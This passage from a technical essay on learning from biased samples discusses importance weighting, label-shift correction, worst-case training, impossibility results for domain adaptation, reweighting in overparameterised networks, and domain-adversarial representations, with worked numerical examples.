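Kernel mean matching still reduced the error when Huang and colleagues selected training cases by label, which seems to contradict all this. In their breast tumour test, a benign tumour entered the training sample with probability 0.1 and a malignant one with probability 0.9. With large training sets, kernel mean matching even did better than weights based on the true selection probabilities. It also beat unweighted training in all seven of their other benchmark runs with selection by label.

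How closely the inputs determine the label explains the tumour result. If they determine it completely, selecting on the label is the same as selecting on the inputs, so P(Y|X) does not change. If they nearly determine it, P(Y|X) changes little at most inputs.

If the back pain rates in Town A were 2% for younger people and 98% for older people, with the same chances of answering, the rates among respondents would be 5.8% and 99.3%, which are close to the truth. The overall rate among respondents would be 75% instead of 50%, mainly because older people would be heavily overrepresented. Weighting by age would bring it down to 52.5%, removing about 90% of the error, compared with only 8% under the original rates of 30% and 60%.

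The tumour data resemble the altered example. Huang and colleagues found that kernel mean matching, which did not use the labels, produced weights proportional to the inverse of the true selection probabilities. It therefore weighted benign tumours more heavily than malignant ones. It could do this only if the diagnosis was largely predictable from the inputs. In another run on the same data, where selection depended on features, the classifiers misdiagnosed only 3% to 5% of test cases.

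The task also helped, because it was to name the more likely class rather than estimate a probability. Selection multiplied the odds of malignancy by nine, which changes the more likely diagnosis only for tumours whose true probability of being malignant is between 10% and 50%. There may be few of those. Hein proved more generally that the best classifier stays the same if selection does not move P(Y|X) across one half for any input.

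However, much of the improvement in the 2006 experiments came from models that were too simple. In 2009, Gretton and colleagues, including the whole 2006 team, repeated the tumour test with a classifier flexible enough to learn the whole input space. Weighting had no consistent effect and often made the results slightly worse.

For the other datasets, they chose the model settings by cross-validation. These are the five datasets they selected by label in both studies. The first two rows give normalised squared error, and the others give the share of examples misclassified.

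| Dataset | 2006: unweighted | 2006: kernel mean matching | 2009: unweighted | 2009: kernel mean matching | 2009: true selection probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Delta Ailerons | 0.51 | 0.401 | 0.64 | 0.613 | 0.405 |
| Haberman | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| USPS digits, 6 or 8 | 0.13 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| USPS digits, 3 or 9 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.014 |

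The two studies selected different numbers of cases, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Even so, kernel mean matching improved on unweighted training in all five rows in 2006 but in only one in 2009. In that row, Delta Ailerons, it reduced the error from 0.64 to 0.613, while weights that used the labels reduced it to 0.405. Most of the possible reduction there depended on information that the input-based weights did not capture.

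Weighting still worked well in a later test. Gretton and colleagues classified 102 prostate tissue samples as normal or tumour from the activity of 12,600 genes. Normal samples entered the training set with probability 0.85 and tumours with probability 0.15, and the remaining samples formed the test set. Weighting by kernel mean matching cut the error from 40% to 8.3%, slightly below the 9.1% achieved by weighting with the true selection probabilities. The conditions probably favoured weighting, because gene activity separates the two kinds of tissue well and the model was linear, with too little data to tune it.

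### Correcting for a known selection ratio

If P(Y|X) is not recoverable from the data, a correction has to rely on some further assumption. The simplest is that selection depends only on the label and that the ratio of the two selection probabilities is known. In Town A this ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the odds of back pain among respondents are three times the odds in the town at each age. Dividing by 3 restores the true rates:

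- Under 50: 0.5625/0.4375 = 1.286, and 1.286/3 = 0.429, which is a probability of 0.3.
- Over 50: 0.818/0.182 = 4.5, and 4.5/3 = 1.5, which is a probability of 0.6.

A developer who only needs a yes-or-no prediction can change the threshold without changing the model. Hein gives the threshold as the selection probability for positive cases divided by the sum of the two selection probabilities, or 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 here. The model's output is below this for younger people and above it for older people, so both predictions are correct. Any value between 1.29 and 4.5 for the ratio of positive to negative selection probability would give the right prediction for both groups in Town A, although only 3 gives the right probabilities.

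People usually know the ratio when they chose it themselves. For example, developers often balance the classes in their training data when one is rare. Medical researchers do something similar in case-control studies, which recruit patients with a disease and compare them with people without it. Such studies can compare groups even if the ratio is unknown, because selection multiplies the odds in every group by the same factor. In Town A, older people's odds of back pain are 3.5 times those of younger people, both among all residents and among respondents. Bareinboim and colleagues cite the odds ratio as a quantity that selection on the outcome leaves unchanged, even though such selection changes P(Y|X).

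Unlabelled inputs can supply an unknown ratio if selection really depends on the label alone. This is label shift, which leaves the ages of people with back pain, and of people without it, distributed as in the town. Among respondents, 66.7% of people with back pain are over 50, as are 36.4% of people without it. Half the town is over 50, so the share π with back pain must satisfy

0.667π + 0.364(1 − π) = 0.5

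The solution is π = 0.45, the true rate in Town A. Comparing it with the rate among respondents gives a ratio of 3. This does not contradict the recoverability theorem, which concerns selected data without outside information.

In Town B the same calculation would also give 0.45, but the true rate is 0.69. A developer who assumes label shift can use the unlabelled ages to complete the correction, but here cannot use them to confirm the assumption. With more than two age groups, the ages could sometimes show that the assumption is false, because there might be no value of π that reproduces the town's age distribution.

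Econometricians have long used James Heckman's two-step method from 1979, which first models who enters the sample and then uses that model to correct a regression. It can handle selection that depends on unrecorded causes, but Bareinboim and colleagues note that it assumes linear relationships and normally distributed errors.

### Training for the worst case

When nobody knows the selection ratio, it may still be possible to assume a limit on how much selection depends on the label. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, let selection depend on the recorded inputs in any way, but assume that

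1/Γ ≤ P(S=1|X, Y) / P(S=1|X) ≤ Γ

for some number Γ of at least 1. With Γ = 1, selection depends on the inputs alone, as in Town B. Town A requires Γ = 2.2, because older people without back pain answer with probability 0.3, while the average for older people is 0.66, which is 2.2 times as high.

The assumption limits how much P(Y|X) can differ between the population and the sample. With Γ = 2.2, the back pain rate could be from 0.26 to 0.80 for younger people and from 0.60 to 0.92 for older people. The method then looks for the predictor with the lowest worst-case expected loss within these limits.

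If the loss is the squared error of a predicted probability, the worst-case predictions are 0.5 for younger people and 0.6 for older people. In Town A, the average squared distance from the true rates is 0.020 for these predictions and 0.058 for the respondents' rates. In Town B, where the respondents' rates are correct, using the worst-case predictions instead adds 0.026 to the expected squared error. The method reduces the error if the data came from Town A, but it does not identify which town they came from.

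For continuous outcomes, Sahoo and colleagues turned the search for the worst case into an ordinary training problem. At each input, the worst distribution multiplies the probability of the outcomes with the largest losses by Γ and divides the probability of the others by Γ. The probabilities still sum to one if the first group makes up 1/(Γ + 1) of the total. With Γ = 2, for example, the third of outcomes with the largest losses count double and the rest count half. One neural network makes the predictions while another estimates, for each input, the loss α(x) that separates the two groups. Both are trained to minimise

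L/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ)α(x) + (Γ − 1/Γ) × max(L − α(x), 0)

where L is the loss of the prediction. If the predictor is flexible enough, the solution does not depend on how the inputs are distributed in the population. A restricted predictor, such as a linear one, also needs importance weights for the inputs.

Sahoo and colleagues first tested the method on records of 19,571 intensive-care patients, from which they drew training samples biased by length of stay. As they raised Γ, the error in predicting length of stay increased on data with the same bias as the training samples and decreased on the original, unbiased data.

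They then trained models on the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey of 2021, an online survey with a response rate of 2% to 10%. Earlier research had found the survey's estimates of anxiety and depression implausibly high and suggested that respondents differed from other people in unmeasured psychological characteristics. The models predicted a score for anxiety and depression from 44 inputs, such as age, income and the state's unemployment rate. The researchers tested them on 423,807 responses to a telephone survey with a response rate of 44%.

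As Γ increased, the loss on the telephone survey first fell and then rose. Weighting the inputs made little difference for the neural network, as expected for a flexible model. The telephone survey is an imperfect stand-in for the population, since more than half of the people contacted did not respond, and the researchers had to convert its mental-health question into the score used online. They could identify the best Γ only because they had outcomes from the telephone survey. They could not have found it from the online responses alone, because Γ = 1 is always consistent with the biased data.

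## Missing overlap, small samples and flexible models

Reweighting can fail even if P(Y|X) is the same in the biased set and the population. The biased set may contain too few of the inputs that matter, or none. A flexible model may also fit its training data so closely that the weights no longer affect the fitted model.

### Interleaved points

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, give an example where covariate shift holds and the inputs look alike, but training still fails. The example uses twelve evenly spaced points on a line. The population consists of the six odd-numbered points, all with label 1, and the biased set consists of the six even-numbered points, all with label 0. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both sets, so there is no input at which P(Y|X) could differ.

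The model is a threshold classifier, which predicts 1 for inputs below some threshold and 0 for the rest. It gets every point in the biased set right only if the threshold is no higher than the first of those points. With such a threshold, it wrongly predicts 0 for at least five of the six points in the population. With 1,000 points in each set, it is wrong on at least 999 of those in the population.

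The two sets of inputs are nearly the same by the measure relevant to threshold classifiers. The inputs on which two threshold classifiers disagree always form an interval, so Ben-David and colleagues compare the share of each set that falls in each interval. Because the points alternate, an interval can contain at most one more point from one set than from the other. The shares differ by at most 1/6 here, or 1/1,000 with 1,000 points in each set. Reweighting the labelled examples cannot help, because they all have label 0.

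The example is artificial, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that real samples are also unlikely to share inputs, because realistic problems have far more possible inputs than sampled ones. For instance, two detailed patient records almost never match exactly. When the samples share no inputs, any labels are consistent with covariate shift. To predict anything, a learner must also assume that similar inputs tend to have similar labels, which is false for the interleaved points.

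Giving each missing point a tiny probability restores overlap, but a training sample may still contain none of these points. Suppose each set has 1,000 points, and the population's points together make up one millionth of the biased distribution. The importance weights now exist, and are about a million for those points, but a training sample of 1,000 cases has only a 0.1% chance of containing any of them. If it contains none, the learner gets the same data as before. A sample of a billion cases would solve this version of the problem, but overlap alone never guarantees that a given sample is large enough, because for any sample size there is a probability small enough to bring the problem back.

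Ben-David and colleagues extended the example to all learning algorithms. They kept the biased set and considered two populations with the same inputs, one where every label is 1 and one where every label is 0. Covariate shift holds for both, and the learner receives the same data in both cases. Any prediction that is right in one population is wrong in the other, so the two error rates add up to 1. So for every algorithm and sample size, the error in one of the populations is at least one half with probability at least one half.

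### When reweighting helps and when it harms

The joint error in the first example is large, because even the best single threshold has errors on the two sets that add up to 5/6. But a small joint error is not enough either if the inputs are far apart. Ben-David and colleagues show this with two tasks in which reweighting has opposite effects.

In both tasks, the inputs in the biased set are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their labels are 1 for inputs up to 0.7, 0 for inputs from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 for inputs above 0.9. (These numbers come from setting the paper's parameter ε to 0.1.) The population's inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Their labels are all 1 in the first task and all 0 in the second.

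Without weights, the best threshold is 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth of the biased set, while a threshold of 1 would misclassify a fifth. Reweighting gives the examples above 0.9 a weight of ten and the rest a weight of zero, so the best threshold becomes 1.

| Training | Threshold | Error in the first task | Error in the second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.7 | 100% | 0% |
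| Reweighted | 1 | 0% | 100% |

In this simple version, the second task violates the covariate shift assumption because the labels above 0.9 differ between the two sets. To prove their theorem, Ben-David and colleagues put interleaved points in that region, so the biased set and the population share no inputs. Exact importance weights no longer exist, but a method that matches the share of inputs in each interval still puts nearly all the weight on the examples above 0.9.

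The learner now receives identical data in the two tasks, and covariate shift holds in both. The joint error is small, at 0.2 in the first task and 0.1 in the second. Yet reweighting removes all the error in one task and causes all of it in the other. Town A and Town B also produced identical data, but Town A violated covariate shift, whereas here the ambiguity comes entirely from the missing overlap.

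Ordinary training without weights is enough for low target error if the training and target input distributions are close and some model in the class has low combined error on both. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that assuming covariate shift as well does not strengthen this guarantee, and that covariate shift cannot replace either condition.

Stronger assumptions help to some extent. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assumed that a small, known class of classifiers contains one that is perfect for the population. Even then, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But they found settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled inputs from the population, and no more labelled examples are needed than usual.

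Kpotufe, in *Some Recent Insights on Transfer Learning*, instead assumes that P(Y|X) changes smoothly, which rules out labels that alternate between neighbouring points. Kpotufe and Guillaume Martinet use a number γ to measure how thinly the biased set covers the population. For any input from the population and any distance r, the share of the biased set that lies within r of that input must be at least a constant times r^γ times the population's share. With γ = 0, the biased set covers every part of the population reasonably well. Larger values allow it to thin out where the population is dense.

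The lowest error that any method can guarantee falls more slowly as labelled data is added when γ is larger. In a fairly easy case with a single input, cutting the excess error to a tenth takes about 32 times as much labelled data if γ = 0 and 1,000 times as much if γ = 3. But learning can succeed even where the importance weights are infinite. For example, if the biased inputs fill a plane and the population lies on a line within it, γ is only 1, because there are training examples close to every point on the line. Under these assumptions, unlabelled inputs reduce the error by at most a constant factor.

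### Effective sample size

Overlap can hold and still leave too few useful cases. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled cases, only 10 of which come from a region that holds half the population. Each of those 10 gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each of the other 990 gets 0.5/0.99 = 0.505. The effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (10 × 50² + 990 × 0.505²) ≈ 40

If outcomes vary equally in the two regions, the weighted average is about as precise as an ordinary average of 40 representative cases. For a disease that affects half the people in each region, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 representative cases. Because half of the estimate depends on 10 people, doubling the number of cases from the other region would raise the effective sample size of about 40 by only 0.2.

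Zhang and colleagues explain that raising the weights to a power below 1 reduces the variance but also weakens the correction. With a power of 0.5, the effective sample size in this example rises to about 600, but the 10 cases from the region that holds half the population carry only 9% of the total weight.

### How the weights affect learning guarantees

*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) studies the case where the developer knows the true weights. Its results depend mainly on the average squared weight in the biased set, d₂ = E_b[w²], which measures how far apart the two input distributions are. The logarithm of d₂ is a Rényi divergence. For a large sample of m cases, the effective sample size is about m/d₂. In the example above, d₂ is about 25.

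Let R be a fixed predictor's error in the population, R_w its weighted error on the training sample, and M the largest possible weight. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R_w + 2M log(1/δ) / (3m) + √(2 d₂ log(1/δ) / m)

For the 1,000 cases above, M is 50. At 95% confidence, the last two terms add up to 0.49, so a weighted error of 10% guarantees only that the true error is below 59%. For a representative sample of the same size, they add up to 0.08. A simpler bound that uses M but not d₂ is useless here, because it allows a gap of 2.1 and an error rate cannot exceed 1.

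Cortes, Mansour and Mohri also proved a lower bound. If the class of predictors includes one that is always wrong, and the weights vary enough, then with some fixed probability the weighted error of some predictor will differ from its true error by at least √((d₂ − 1)/4m), which is 7.8 percentage points here. The guaranteed probability is only about 0.1%, but the result shows that the dependence on d₂ is not just a weakness of the upper bound.

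The largest possible weight can matter little if large weights are rare. A blog post, *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), gives the example of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 0.05. The weights have no upper limit because the density ratio keeps growing in the tail. But inputs that far out almost never occur, and d₂ is only 1.0025, so 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of about 997. When the weights are unbounded but d₂ is finite, the gap still shrinks at least as fast as m^(−3/8), compared with m^(−1/2) for bounded weights.

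If d₂ is infinite, even the true weights can fail in practice. For normal distributions, d₂ is infinite when the ratio of the biased set's standard deviation to the population's is less than about 0.71. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri tested ratios above and below this limit with simulated two-dimensional data. At a ratio of 0.75, the error fell fairly quickly as the training sample grew, but at 0.3 it was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples. In a sample like the second, a few extreme points receive very large weights and largely determine which predictor the algorithm chooses.

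In the 0.75 case, capping the weights made no difference until the researchers capped the largest 1%, which made the results worse. They got better results by sorting the examples into groups by weight and giving each example its group's average weight. They expect capping to be more useful when large weights come from estimation errors.

### The cost of estimating weights

In their 2008 paper, Cortes and colleagues compared a predictor trained with the true weights to one trained with weights from kernel mean matching. They proved that the difference between their errors in the population is at most a constant times

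(1/λ) × √cond(K) × √(B²/m + 1/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty on complicated predictors, B is the largest possible weight, and m and n are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled inputs. The condition number cond(K), the largest eigenvalue of the similarity matrix K divided by the smallest, is high when some training inputs are nearly identical.

With plenty of unlabelled inputs, the bound is proportional to B/√m, where B is the largest weight and m is the number of labelled examples. Doubling B therefore requires four times as many labelled examples to keep the bound the same. If the condition number stays the same, B = 50 requires 2,500 times as many as B = 1.

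Cortes and colleagues also tested the method on nine regression datasets where selection depended only on the inputs. For each dataset they tried ten directions of bias and kept the one where the true weights helped most, which favoured reweighting. The true weights reduced the error on all nine, but kernel mean matching increased it on four. On California housing prices, for example, the normalised squared error rose from 0.395 to 0.595. A simpler method reduced the error on all nine. It grouped similar cases with a decision tree and weighted each group by the inverse of the fraction of its cases that were sampled.

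Having many inputs makes both problems worse. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, note that a shift in an input unrelated to the label still changes the weights and can add variance. Suppose 20 independent, normally distributed inputs each differ in mean by half a standard deviation between the two sets. For one input, d₂ is 1.284, and for all 20 it is 1.284 to the 20th power, or about 148. By this measure, 1,000 labelled cases are equivalent to about 7, even if none of the inputs affects the label. Following Zadrozny's advice to include every variable that affects selection can therefore make the weights more variable.

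Jiao and colleagues propose learning a small number of features, Z, that keep all the information about the label, then computing weights from those features alone. If the features do keep all of it, the error bound depends on the number of features rather than the number of inputs. At their rates, and for a moderately smooth relationship, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data for 5 features, but 2^52 times as much for 100 inputs. If the features lose some information about the label, P(Y|Z) can differ between the two sets even though P(Y|X) does not.

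### Networks that fit every training example

Weights on training examples matter when a model cannot avoid every error, because they determine which errors add most to the training loss. A large neural network can often fit all its training examples, which leaves no trade-off between errors for the weights to affect.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image classifier on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to that number. For each weighting, a majority vote of nine runs decided the model's answer on each test image, and on average 82% of the differently weighted models agreed. Runs that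 differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time.

The effect can take a long time to disappear. Byrd and Lipton also trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually train BERT on such tasks for three or four passes through the data, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle.

The reason is easiest to see in a linear model with squared error. Suppose the model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and outcomes 2 and 3. The first example changes only the first parameter, and the second example changes only the second parameter. Training therefore ends at (2, 3, 0) whatever weights the examples are given. A larger weight on the first example only makes the first parameter reach 2 sooner.

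In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved that weighted training and ordinary unweighted training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) reach the same solution for linear models with more parameters than examples, provided no training input is a linear combination of the others. Each training step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits all the data. The result also covers methods that change the weights during training, as long as the weights settle at positive values. For very wide neural networks, the weighted and unweighted versions make almost identical predictions.

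Classifiers usually minimise a logistic loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it, so training keeps increasing the parameters. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, the learned boundary approaches the one with the widest gap between them. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, analysed why weights lose their influence over this process. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain it intuitively. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies do not change the width of the gap. The same reasoning applies to Zadrozny's support vector machine.

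If the network has learned P(Y|X) correctly, it doesn't need importance weights. But it can fit every training example without learning P(Y|X) correctly, because some labels may be wrong or unusual. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, the network fitted them all, and weighting still had little effect.

### Restoring the effect of the weights

One response is to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. With an L2 penalty, the effect depends on the penalty's strength as well as on the weights, and they knew of no principled way to choose that strength.

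A weak penalty is not enough to make weighted training give a different result from unweighted training. Zhai and colleagues proved that if a very wide network trained with a penalty still has an average squared error below ε on the training data, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most an amount proportional to √ε. In a small test with six images of handwritten digits, weighted and unweighted training reached the same parameters under a weak penalty. A penalty 100 times as strong kept the parameters different, but also kept the model from fitting the training data.

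Stopping training early has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues found that it improved test accuracy when combined with weights. But Zhai and colleagues note that in benchmarks of real applications, reweighting methods did not significantly outperform ordinary training even with early stopping. The proofs by Zhai and colleagues do not cover early stopping, because they assume that training continues indefinitely.

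Discarding data can reduce bias when weighting examples does not. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cats or dogs from the training set, the network's predictions shifted towards the other class, and weighting the remaining examples did not reverse the shift. Wang and colleagues found that training on a balanced subset was a strong baseline, although it wastes data.

Wang and colleagues also changed the loss function. Let z measure how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary. For large z, the logistic loss is close to e^(−z), and multiplying it by a weight w has the same effect as subtracting log w from z. A weight of 256 is therefore equivalent to subtracting only about 5.5, which matters less as z grows during training. If the loss falls like 1/z instead, the same weight is equivalent to dividing z by 256, however large z becomes.

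For a linear classifier trained on imbalanced classes, they proved that the new loss can bring the test error close to zero in cases where the logistic loss leaves it at 1/8 or more. The best weights in their analysis are the cubes of the usual ones, so a class that is ten times too rare gets a weight of about 1,000. They also tested neural networks on images of cats and dogs with ten times as many cats, and on face photographs in which hair colour was related to gender. With weights, networks trained with the new loss were up to 9 percentage points more accurate than those trained with the usual one.

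Most of these experiments weighted examples by class or group, so they did not directly test weights computed from inputs. One small project, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), did test covariate shift. It reports little difference in accuracy across three experiments, possibly because the datasets were unsuitable. Jiao and colleagues got more encouraging results when they compared four versions of their method on six real and synthetic datasets. The version that combined learned features with weights had the highest average accuracy.

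## Learned representations that look alike in both sets

Reweighting requires the two datasets to overlap. If the labelled images are black and white and the population's images are in colour, no importance weights exist. An invariant representation can still make such datasets comparable, because its features Z have the same distribution in both. A neural network called an encoder computes Z. The developer trains a classifier on the biased set to predict the label from Z, then applies the encoder and classifier to the population.

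For this method, the argument for alignment also requires that the features keep what the label depends on. That premise is too weak, because features can keep everything about the label within each set and still match up the wrong cases across the two sets.

### The bound behind the method

The usual justification is an upper bound on the error in the population that Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues proved in 2007 for any class of yes-or-no predictors. Let ε_b(h) and ε_u(h) be the error of a predictor h on the biased and unbiased sets, and let h* be the predictor in the class with the lowest joint error. The proof has three steps.

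1. ε_u(h) is at most ε_u(h*) plus the share of the population on which h and h* disagree.
2. That share is at most the share of the biased set on which they disagree, plus d. Here d is the largest difference between the two sets in how often any two predictors from the class disagree.
3. Wherever h and h* disagree, one of them is wrong, so on the biased set they disagree at most ε_b(h) + ε_b(h*) of the time.

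Together these give

ε_u(h) ≤ ε_b(h) + d + λ, where λ = ε_b(h*) + ε_u(h*)

If the error on the biased set is 5%, the distance d is 0.10 and the best joint error λ is 0.04, the error in the population is at most 19%. A developer can measure the error on the biased set with the labelled data and estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but λ depends on the population's labels, which the developer doesn't have.

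Domain-adversarial training is designed to make the first two terms small. Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues described the best-known version, the domain-adversarial neural network or DANN, in 2016. It trains the encoder together with two classifiers that take Z as input. The label classifier learns to predict labels on the biased set, and the domain classifier learns to tell which set an input came from. The encoder learns to make the label classifier more accurate and the domain classifier less accurate, so it receives the domain classifier's training signal with the sign reversed. If training succeeds completely, the domain classifier does no better than chance, and Z has the same distribution in both sets. Other methods replace the domain classifier with a direct measure of the distance between the two distributions, such as the difference in average features that kernel mean matching minimises.

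These methods have had successes. A standard test uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as the biased set, and MNIST-M, the same kind of digits laid over colour photographs, as the population. The raw images in the two sets do not overlap. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) reports that earlier researchers reached over 55% accuracy on MNIST-M by training on MNIST alone, over 80% by also using unlabelled MNIST-M images, and over 95% by using MNIST-M labels.

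However, the bound does not explain these successes, because the method can change λ. The classifier can use only the encoder's output Z, so λ becomes the best joint error of any predictor based on Z. Johansson and colleagues show that moving from the inputs to Z can never raise d or lower λ. During training, we can measure any fall in d but not any rise in λ.

### A perfect alignment with the labels reversed

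In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give an example in which λ rises from 0 to its worst value. Each input is a single number. In the biased set, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5 and 0 below. In the population, inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and 0 above. A predictor that answers 1 between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 elsewhere, is right on every case in both sets.

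Suppose the encoder adds 1 to every input in the biased set and subtracts 1 from every input in the population. Z is then spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both sets, so the two distributions are perfectly aligned. But the biased-set input −0.25, which has label 1, and the population input 1.75, which has label 0, both become 0.75. Whatever a classifier predicts at 0.75 is right in one set and wrong in the other. The same is true at every other value of Z, so any classifier's error rates on the two sets add up to 1. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the biased set is therefore wrong on every input in the population.

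| | Error on the biased set | Distance d | Best joint error λ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After the encoder | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The encoder has moved the whole of the bound from a term that the developer can see to one that the developer can't.

An encoder that still adds 1 to the biased inputs but turns each population input x into 2 − x would have worked. Z is again spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both sets, and now label 1 corresponds to Z above 0.5 in both. The two encoders achieve the same perfect alignment and the same zero error on the biased set, so they score equally on the training objective. If the population's labels were reversed, only the first encoder would work. As in the impossibility examples of 2010, the inputs in the two sets do not overlap, so the data are consistent with both labellings.

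Covariate shift holds in this example, as it did for the interleaved points, because no input occurs in both sets. P(Y|Z), however, is exactly reversed. Zhao and colleagues therefore proved another upper bound, which includes this difference explicitly. Let f_b and f_u be the labelling functions, which give the probability of label 1 at each point in the biased set and in the population. Then

ε_u(h) ≤ ε_b(h) + d′ + min(E_b|f_b − f_u|, E_u|f_b − f_u|)

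where d′ is a distance between the inputs much like d. The last term is the average gap between the labelling functions, taken over whichever set makes it smaller. For a classifier that uses Z, the functions and distances are those of Z, and in the example the last term is 1. If P(Y|Z) is the same in both sets, the last term is zero, and a small error on the biased set together with matching features is enough.

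The bound shows that alignment requires an unchanged P(Y|Z), which an unchanged P(Y|X) does not guarantee. But it does not help a developer choose an encoder. Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues object in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) that the labelling functions of Z change with the encoder and are unknown in practice, so a bound of this form is not very informative.

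### Features that discard information

The simplest way to make two sets look alike is to discard whatever distinguishes them. In the extreme case, the encoder maps every input to the same representation. The developer would notice that because the classifier would also do badly on the biased set, but a partial loss of information is harder to notice.

In the screening example, the sample contains too many women over 50 who had a recent screening, and these women have a lower cancer rate than others their age. If Z contains both age and screening history, P(Y|Z) is the same in both sets. If the encoder drops screening history and keeps only age, covariate shift becomes conditional shift, and the cancer rate for women over 50 is 3% in the population but 1.5% in the sample.

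Domain-adversarial training encourages this. Screening history is the variable that best reveals whether a woman came from the sample, so an encoder that keeps it helps the domain classifier. Zadrozny advised including every variable that affects selection, but the alignment penalty favors removing them. Screening history also helps the label classifier predict cancer, so whether the encoder keeps it depends on how heavily the developer weights the penalty.

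Johansson and colleagues give a general formula in which P(Y|Z) is the average of P(Y|X) over all the inputs that the encoder maps to Z, weighted by how often each input occurs in the given set. The averages for the two sets are guaranteed to agree only if the encoder is invertible, meaning that X can be recovered from Z. They may still agree if it is not, for example when the lost information has nothing to do with the label.

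They also show that discarding the wrong variable can make every prediction in the population wrong. In their example, inputs are points in a square, and the label is 1 in the upper half. The biased set fills the upper left and lower right quarters, while the population fills the upper right and lower left. The encoder can keep only one coordinate. Either coordinate has the same distribution in both sets and predicts the label perfectly on the biased set. A classifier that uses the vertical coordinate is also perfect in the population, but one that uses the horizontal coordinate learns that points on the left have label 1, and so misclassifies every point in the population.

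An invertible encoder would avoid this loss of information, but it could not create overlap where the inputs have none, and creating overlap was the reason for learning features. Johansson and colleagues proved an error bound that describes this trade-off in three terms. The first is the importance-weighted error where the biased set is dense enough in Z. The second covers regions where the biased set is too thin, and multiplies the population's excess share by the largest possible loss. The third is the difference between the predictor's true error in the population and the error it would have there if P(Y|Z) were the same as in the biased set. This third term is zero for invertible encoders and unobservable for others. Johansson and colleagues suggest keeping it small by also training the network to reconstruct the input from Z, as some earlier methods did. Reconstruction would discourage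 the encoder from dropping screening history, although a good reconstruction of most of an input can still omit the detail that matters.

### Unequal label proportions

Suppose 50% of cases in the biased set and 90% of cases in the population are positive. If the learned representation Z has exactly the same distribution in both sets, a classifier that uses only Z must predict "positive" at the same rate, r, in both. It therefore misclassifies at least |0.5 − r| of the biased set and at least |0.9 − r| of the population. The two error rates add up to at least 0.4 for any r.

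Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this result for two groups of people, where equal rates of positive predictions are a fairness standard called demographic parity. The proof uses nothing specific to fairness, so it also applies to a biased set and a population. It holds for every algorithm and any amount of data. The two sets can split the minimum total error of 0.4 in different ways. With r = 0.7, each could have an error of 0.2, and with r = 0.9 the population could have none. But training minimises the error on the biased set, where the labels are, so it pushes r towards 0.5 and shifts the whole 0.4 to the population.

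Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, tested these proportions on simulated data. Each class was a cluster of points whose position in the population overlapped slightly with its position in the biased set. Training on the biased set alone gave 89.4% accuracy in the population. DANN gave 59.1%, just under the argument's 60% limit for a classifier that makes no errors on the biased set. When both sets had equal numbers of each class, DANN and all the other alignment methods exceeded 99%, while training on the biased set alone did not.

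The two sets often have different label proportions even when covariate shift holds, because changing how often each input occurs usually changes how often each label occurs. Importance weighting corrects the label proportions along with the inputs, as it did in the screening example when the sample had the right cancer rate at each age. Exact invariance without weights cannot correct the label proportions, because it makes the predicted rate the same in both sets.

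Zhao and colleagues had proved a lower bound of their own, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. This is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. Measured in bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Their bound is

ε_b(h) + ε_u(h) ≥ ½ (D_Y − D_Z)²

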